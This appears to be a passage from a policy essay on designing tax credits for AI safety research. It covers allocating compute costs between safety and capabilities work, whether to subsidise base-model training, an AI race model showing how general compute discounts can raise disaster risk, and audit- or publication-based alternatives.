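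An auditor may also have to judge what an agent did, because a request to make a safety test run faster could produce software that speeds up all the company's training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to make such judgments public. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A tax authority could examine the same kind of evidence in confidence, but the public would have to trust its decision.

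The unit of use matters for shared tools too. Suppose the safety and capabilities teams each run 1,000 tests on a $20 million evaluation system. Splitting the $20 million by number of tests assigns $10 million to safety. If the safety team breaks each of its tests into three smaller ones, safety's share rises to $15 million. Computing time is the better measure because it would stay about the same.

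The credit should exclude ordinary security, because a company already has reason to protect its trade secrets. Otherwise a company with a $200 million security department could move it into the safety division and collect $50 million. The credit could still cover listed measures that companies are unlikely to adopt on their own. An isolated network for the most dangerous models might be one, though Anthropic is skeptical that isolated networks are feasible in the next year or two.

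### Should the credit help pay for the base model?

The base model is the hardest case, because its cost accounts for the whole difference between incremental cost and the Shapley value. Safety researchers use the model every day, which is a real argument for including part of its cost in the credit. If the credit covers models trained only for safety research but not shared ones, a company also has a reason to train an unnecessary second model.

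The argument against is that the company would have trained the model anyway, so under the Shapley value the government pays $125 million toward a cost that safety work didn't cause. The rule assigns half the model's cost to safety, and the government pays a quarter of that half, so the credit is in effect a 12.5 percent discount on base model training. If the company spends $2 billion on the model instead of $1 billion, it receives another $125 million without doing any more safety research. Dividing the model's cost by GPU-hours reduces the discount to 1.5 percent.

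Leaving the base model out seems clearly better to the extent that the goal is more safety research. A government could spend the same $225 million by paying 56.25 percent of the $400 million that safety adds. The company would then receive 56 cents instead of 25 for each extra dollar it spends on safety research, and nothing for extra base model training. The main drawback is that relabeling also becomes more profitable. A company that passes off $100 million of capabilities work as safety would receive $56 million instead of $25 million, so the government would need stronger audits.

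The credit could still cover training that a company does only for safety, such as training a small model to deceive so that researchers can test ways of detecting deception. The company should have to repay the credit if it later builds a product from that model.

### Can cheaper compute make AI less safe?

A discount on base model training might seem harmless if the company also does more safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show how it could make a disaster more likely. In their model, companies race to develop an advanced AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between safety and performance, which corresponds roughly to capabilities work:

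- Performance: p = B × Xₚ^β
- Safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive the company is at each. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the results grow with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of the companies' total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is s / (1 + s), and in the main version everyone is safe only if every company avoids a disaster. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody receives the prize and every company loses d.

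If a company doubles both kinds of compute, its safety level, s, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the factor is 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, so safety falls. More generally, Jensen and colleagues find that when the companies are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β.

The study doesn't examine a 25 percent credit, but its equations can show what one would do. This example has two identical companies with the exponents above, A = 10, B = 1, d = 1 and a compute price of 1:

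| Subsidy for both companies | Change in safety compute | Change in performance compute | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.9% |
| 25% off all compute | +37% | +29% | 11.2% |
| 25% off safety compute only | +26% | +7% | 10.2% |

The general discount increases safety compute the most but still makes a disaster more likely, because the systems also become more powerful and harder to make safe. The targeted discount reduces the risk, although performance compute rises slightly because a lower chance of disaster makes winning the race more worthwhile.

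Cost allocation determines which of these subsidies a government actually provides. If companies can label all their compute as safety compute, the targeted discount becomes the general one. A credit that covers part of the base model's cost is somewhere between the two.

The percentages depend on the chosen values and shouldn't count as forecasts. If θ were less than 1 in this example, the general discount would also reduce the risk. Jensen and colleagues assume that companies choose once, at the same time, with full knowledge of one another's costs, and that compute is their only input. In their model, no company can enter or leave the race. They solved the model for many sets of values and describe their results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

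A modest subsidy for just one company can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. A very large one can make the outcome almost certainly safe, because the rival can no longer compete and the favored company can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes that better performance helps a company win but doesn't make the prize larger.

In the model, subsidizing a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces safety. A government should therefore be wary of giving a general compute discount to whichever company has the best reputation for safety.

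### Ways to avoid dividing the cost

An AI company could put its safety researchers in a separate company that buys compute by contract. The separate company's invoices and payroll would then show the cost of safety work without an allocation key. Epoch AI describes a similar arrangement already used to finance chips, in which a company called AI XPV Platform borrows money, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Keeping the racks, lease and debt in one company makes the risks easier for each party to understand.

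AI XPV Platform's lenders have reason to examine the lease because its payments repay their loans. A safety company owned by an AI developer could overpay its parent, as NYNEX's telephone companies allegedly overpaid their purchasing affiliate. If it paid $4 instead of $2.50 for each of 100 million GPU-hours, the recorded safety cost would rise by $150 million and the credit by $37.5 million. A subsidy rule would need to limit the price to the parent's average cost or the market price, whichever is lower. It could also require the parent to provide its base model for no more than the cost of providing access. Whatever the price, the researchers might still lose informal contact with the people who build the models.

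Grants of compute to outside researchers avoid the parent company's accounts. At $2.50 an hour, $100 million would buy 40 million GPU-hours for universities and nonprofits. The $234 million that the imaginary company gained by switching allocation keys would buy almost 94 million, close to what its own safety team uses in a year. But outside researchers often can't study a company's unreleased models or training methods without its cooperation.

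AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring companies to either spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research that they publish or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors would check that a company had published the code and results, which is much easier than deciding whether each job was for safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

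The deterrent would be weaker with a 25 percent credit, because the company would pay only 75 cents of each dollar. Publication could also make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best models and production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them to competitors. AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. It would start with a minimum of perhaps 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the minimum to about 25 percent if the system worked.

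A subsidy could also depend on how safe a company is, regardless of what it spends on safety. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three policies in a similar model of an AI race:

1. A discount on compute and other inputs for safety research only.
2. A subsidy on all spending for companies whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough.
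3. A penalty for companies that fail the audit.

All three generally do better than a compute subsidy that companies can use as they like. The second and third can be much more effective than the first, both in how much safety they produce and in what they cost. Companies might even welcome a penalty, since each could then be more confident that its rivals wouldn't cut corners.

The second policy does not require dividing costs between safety and capabilities. If the government paid 1 percent of the imaginary company's entire $10.4 billion bill, the company would receive $104 million, about the same as from a 25 percent credit on incremental cost. The company would qualify only if it would meet the safety standard after receiving the money, because a company that looks safe before a subsidy might use the money to race faster.

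The model assumes that an auditor can tell whether a company meets the standard. In practice, judging this may be harder than dividing a compute bill. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence in its Anthropic assessment, which covered only how much AI was speeding up research, had several plausible interpretations. A safety auditor would have to make a yes-or-no decision worth $104 million using similarly uncertain evidence.

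AI Futures Project thinks assessments of existential risk are the best basis for regulation if governments can do them well, but it expects companies to press assessors for favorable results. It also warns that such a system may do too little for alignment research that produces results only in the long run. A five-year interpretability project wouldn't help a company pass this year's assessment, so the project would still need a grant or a credit on its direct costs.
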